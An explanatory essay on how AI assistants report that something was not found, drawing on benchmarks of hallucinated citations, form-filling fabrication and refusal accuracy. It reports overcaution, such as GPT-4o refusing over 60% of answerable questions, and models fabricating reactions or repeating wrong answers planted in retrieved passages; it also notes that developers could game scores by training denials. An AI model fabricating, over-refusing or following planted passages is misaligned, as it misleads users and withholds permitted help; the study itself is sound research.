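"I found no trace of a Dock Hill strike" describes only the search, while "There was no Dock Hill strike" is a claim about history. The difference matters most for subjects that a search would probably miss even if they were real.

An obscure strike may have left records only on paper. A recent one may not be in the search index yet, so the reply should include the date of the search. A strike in a non-English-speaking country may appear online only under its original name, and the assistant should try that name before reporting anything. For a private person or an internal project, finding nothing in a public web search is almost no evidence either way, because there may be no public record even if the person or project exists.

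*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education research, sets a suitably high standard for claiming that something doesn't exist. It classifies a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches fail and the reference contains verifiably fabricated details. For a strike, comparable evidence might be a complete register of strikes that doesn't list it, or the PhantomBench table that labels the name as generated.

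A lower standard of evidence can lead to false reports of absence, as İlter's paper shows. Its first version reported that 17.0% of the citations it examined were "phantoms" because they led to no digital object. In many cases, the software had misread the identifiers. İlter later traced 731 of the phantoms to references in the original files. Of these, 652 led to the cited work, and none was fabricated. The corrected version separates "not found" from "not checked", so a broken lookup no longer counts as evidence of absence.

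Automatic reference checkers still make this kind of mistake. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 71 real references and 33 problematic ones. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the real references. RefChecker caught 32 of the problematic references but flagged 36 real ones, so more than half of its warnings were false.

### What a good report of absence contains

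An assistant that declines to confirm the name in a question can still make false claims about related subjects. Jung and Gonen found false or invented claims of this kind in 11 of 64 abstentions (17.2%). The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 28%. In another of their examples, Qwen 3 8B replied that the "Delta Air train crash" didn't seem to be a well-documented event, but then described a Delta plane grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment near Atlanta's airport. A user would have to check that claim separately.

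How a model abstains also reveals little about whether a name is invented or just rare. Jung and Gonen compared how often models used each of the five types of abstention for different kinds of name, on a scale from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no overlap). Across eight models, the median difference was 0.09 between invented and rare names and 0.43 between invented and common ones. These models had no search tool, whereas an assistant that has searched can say something more specific than that it doesn't recognize the name.

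When an AI reports that it found no match, it should start with what it searched. *PseudoBench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, prompts its citation checker to briefly describe the evidence, such as which databases it searched and that no record matched. A checker without search tools must say so.

The assistant should then describe the nearest match and how it differs. One fabricated reference that İlter found was to a paper called "ContrastiveMix" by Lin, Chen and Liu, on understanding spoken language. A real paper by Do, Lee and Hwang introduced a method called ContrastiveMix, but that paper is about information retrieval. Giving only the real paper's name would make the false reference look correct. If the assistant also listed the differences, the user could decide whether this was the paper they wanted.

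Finally, the assistant can ask for a second identifying detail, as with similar names, or for another spelling. It is also worth asking where the user came across the name, since a name from a parish history deserves another search more than one from a chatbot. For Dock Hill, the reply might be:

"I searched the web for 'Dock Hill' with 'miners' strike' and 'colliery', and found no page that mentions such a strike. The closest results are about the national strike of 1984–85. A small local strike may have left no record online. Do you know the county, or where you read about it?"

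This reply includes few details about the national strike, so there is little in it to get wrong.

Developers can have ordinary software choose the reason for an abstention and pass it to the model before the model writes its answer. The software in *PassiveQA* (2026) does this, distinguishing a topic missing from the collection from one that is present without the necessary detail. The search tool can also help, since Chandradevan and colleagues found that the wording of a null result affects how often some assistants abstain. Developers can also train a model to explain its abstentions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small model that was rewarded in training for abstaining and for then giving a correct explanation. The model improved at both, but the paper leaves tool-using assistants to future research.

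### Forms with no place for "not found"

Developers often have a model fill in a form instead of writing prose, so that other software can read the result. A form for historical events might require a start year, leaving the model no way to report that the search found no such event.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how the answer format affects fabrication in 13 models. Each model received a social media post with its like and reply counts but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people had reacted. The post and question stayed the same while the format changed. One version asked for two to four sentences of free text, another was a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or empty fields, and the strictest was a form that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a typical quotation. The test concerns missing evidence rather than nonexistent entities.

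| Model | Fabricated: free text | Fabricated: form with an escape value | Fabricated: form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 chose the escape value every time it was available, so it could evidently detect that it lacked evidence. Without that option, it invented a reaction in all 40 runs. Haiku scored 0% on the strictest form because it ignored the form and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus refused the form in 39 of 53 runs. These refusals are honest, but software that expects a completed form may treat them as errors.

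The 100% figures mostly measure whether a model follows the instruction to fill in the form, because the strictest form can't be completed without fabricating. The form with an escape value is a fairer test, and the open models did badly on it. Only Gemma 4 26B fabricated much less with the escape value than in free text (60% compared with 88%).

In a further test, Usman used software that restricted open models to valid entries, including the escape value. Across 203 trials, the models never used the escape value for the sentiment, themes or quotation. They used it 12 times for a less important field, the level of controversy, so they were able to produce it.

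Telling models not to infer sentiment didn't reliably prevent fabrication either. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut fabrication in free text from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of six models, although Usman ran only ten trials per model.

The type of field also affects whether models fabricate. In a second task, the models filled in a form about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 supplied a sentiment in all 20 runs but never invented a quotation. It could write "no quote available" in the quotation field, but the sentiment field accepted only values from a fixed list. Some sentiments were reasonable guesses, such as "frustrated" for a customer who had already made contact three times, but the scoring counts them as fabrications.

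Requiring a year for the Dock Hill strike would be as risky as the sentiment field, because a numeric field has no room for a disclaimer. A safer form would allow an empty year and require a status, such as "no trace found" or "search failed", with the same distinctions as the tool replies described earlier. It could also include a field for the event's name as it appears in the source, to show when the model has substituted a different event without saying so. Developers should test whether their model uses these options, because many of Usman's models ignored a simpler one.

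### Refusing for the right reason

A status field is useful only if the model chooses the right value. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding flaws to questions and passages that models had previously handled well. The six types of flaw included missing information, contradictions and false premises, such as a question about a company's nonexistent "Mars division". The models had to either answer or give the code for the flaw. Each flaw came in three strengths, and the mildest left the question answerable, so the test also detected unnecessary refusals.

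With short questions about a single passage, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, gave the right code for 73.0% of the questions it should have refused. With several documents, it did so for only 36.1%, and the best model on that task, DeepSeek-R1, did so for 47.4%. GPT-4o was far too cautious on the short questions, refusing more than 60% of the answerable ones, though it failed to refuse only 4.3% of the unanswerable ones.

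These models are now old, but their failure is still relevant to invented names. They used "missing information" as a default, choosing it for 25% of the short questions when it was the right code for only about 11%. For Dock Hill, a reply that the date is missing would imply that the strike happened. Models did better on *HopRefusalBench*, where those that declined usually gave the right reason, but they had fewer types of flaw to tell apart.

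More reasoning raised Claude 4 Sonnet's refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training method had a clearer effect in the OLMo-2 family, where models trained on comparisons between better and worse replies refused correctly more often, at every size, than models trained only on example replies.

### Passages with a wrong answer

A model that reliably refuses to answer when evidence is missing may still accept false information from a page. Setiawan tested both situations with the same questions. Three small models, told to abstain when the passages were insufficient, almost never answered from irrelevant passages. In the harder condition, one passage gave a plausible wrong answer, such as Anne Archer instead of the singer Tami Lynn.

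With the same instruction, the models now answered 41.6% of the questions on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%. The altered passages, like the humorist's post about Dock Hill, contain enough information to answer the question, but that information is wrong, so the instruction doesn't apply to them.

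Setiawan also tried two checks against the model's memory. In both, the model answers the question again without any passages. In one, the model abstains if the two answers disagree. In the other, a second model looks for passages that contradict the answer from memory.

| Method | Answered from misleading passages | Lost correct answers when the passages were good |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 0% (the baseline) |
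| Comparing the two answers | 13.3% | 49.8% |
| Looking for contradicting passages | 14.0% | 31.0% |

Both checks would give little protection against pages about invented things, because they accept the answer from the passages when the model has no confident answer from memory. On one set of questions, Phi-4-mini abstained 95% of the time when answering from memory, and comparing answers lowered its error rate only from 13.6% to 13.0%. A model with no information about Dock Hill would also have no confident answer to compare. The checks could therefore suppress many correct answers about real strikes and still accept the humorist's date.

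### How penalties change the ranking

The value of such caution depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compares three commercial RAG products under different penalties for wrong answers. The researchers collected one web page for each of 1,000 factual questions and asked every question three times. They found that 18 pages lacked the answer and kept these accidental gaps as a test. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products.

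Each product had 54 attempts at the gap questions. Google's answered 53 times, OpenAI's 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. The difference between the last two could easily be chance. Google's and OpenAI's products had instructions to decline when the documents lacked an answer, while CustomGPT.ai's did not. Of Google's 53 answers, 33 were correct, presumably from memory.

The scoring used the penalty scheme described earlier, which deducts k points for a wrong answer. The researchers also counted every answer to a gap question as wrong, even if it was true. In the table, the first score in each pair is the published one, and the second is recalculated with true answers to gap questions counted as correct.

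| Product | No penalty | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.948 | 0.925 / 0.929 | 0.862 / 0.872 | 0.757 / 0.777 |
| Google | 0.968 | 0.916 / 0.938 | 0.793 / 0.848 | 0.588 / 0.698 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.866 | 0.840 / 0.844 | 0.767 / 0.777 | 0.645 / 0.665 |

Google's product ranks first when there is no penalty because it almost never declines to answer. In the published scores, it drops to second at k = 1 and last at k = 9. The drop is partly due to the rule for true answers. Without that rule, the product ranks first at k = 1 and second at k = 9. The rule makes sense for a company that wants answers only from its own documents, but less sense for a general assistant.

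CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer 334 times, and 289 of those refusals were on questions that the collection could answer. In 258 of these, its search had returned no sources. If it had told users each time that the documents didn't contain the answer, it would have been wrong in 87% of cases. Saying "My search found nothing in the documents" would have been much safer.

The best policy also depends on how many questions concern invented things. Suppose one assistant always answers. It is right about real subjects 97% of the time, wrong 3% of the time, and fabricates about every invented one. A more cautious assistant is right about real subjects 88% of the time, wrong 2% of the time, and declines the rest, including every question about an invented subject. If u is the share of questions about invented subjects, the cautious assistant scores higher when

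$$uk>(1-u)(0.09-0.01k)$$

With a one-point penalty, caution improves the score only if more than 7.4% of the questions are about invented subjects. A four-point penalty lowers that threshold to 1.2%.

Such a score still treats all abstentions alike. If a grader counts denials as abstentions, "I found no trace of a strike at Hem Heath" and "there was never a strike at Hem Heath" both earn zero, although the second is false. A test of search-enabled assistants should penalise false denials as wrong answers. Otherwise, developers could improve their scores by training assistants to deny that obscure things exist.
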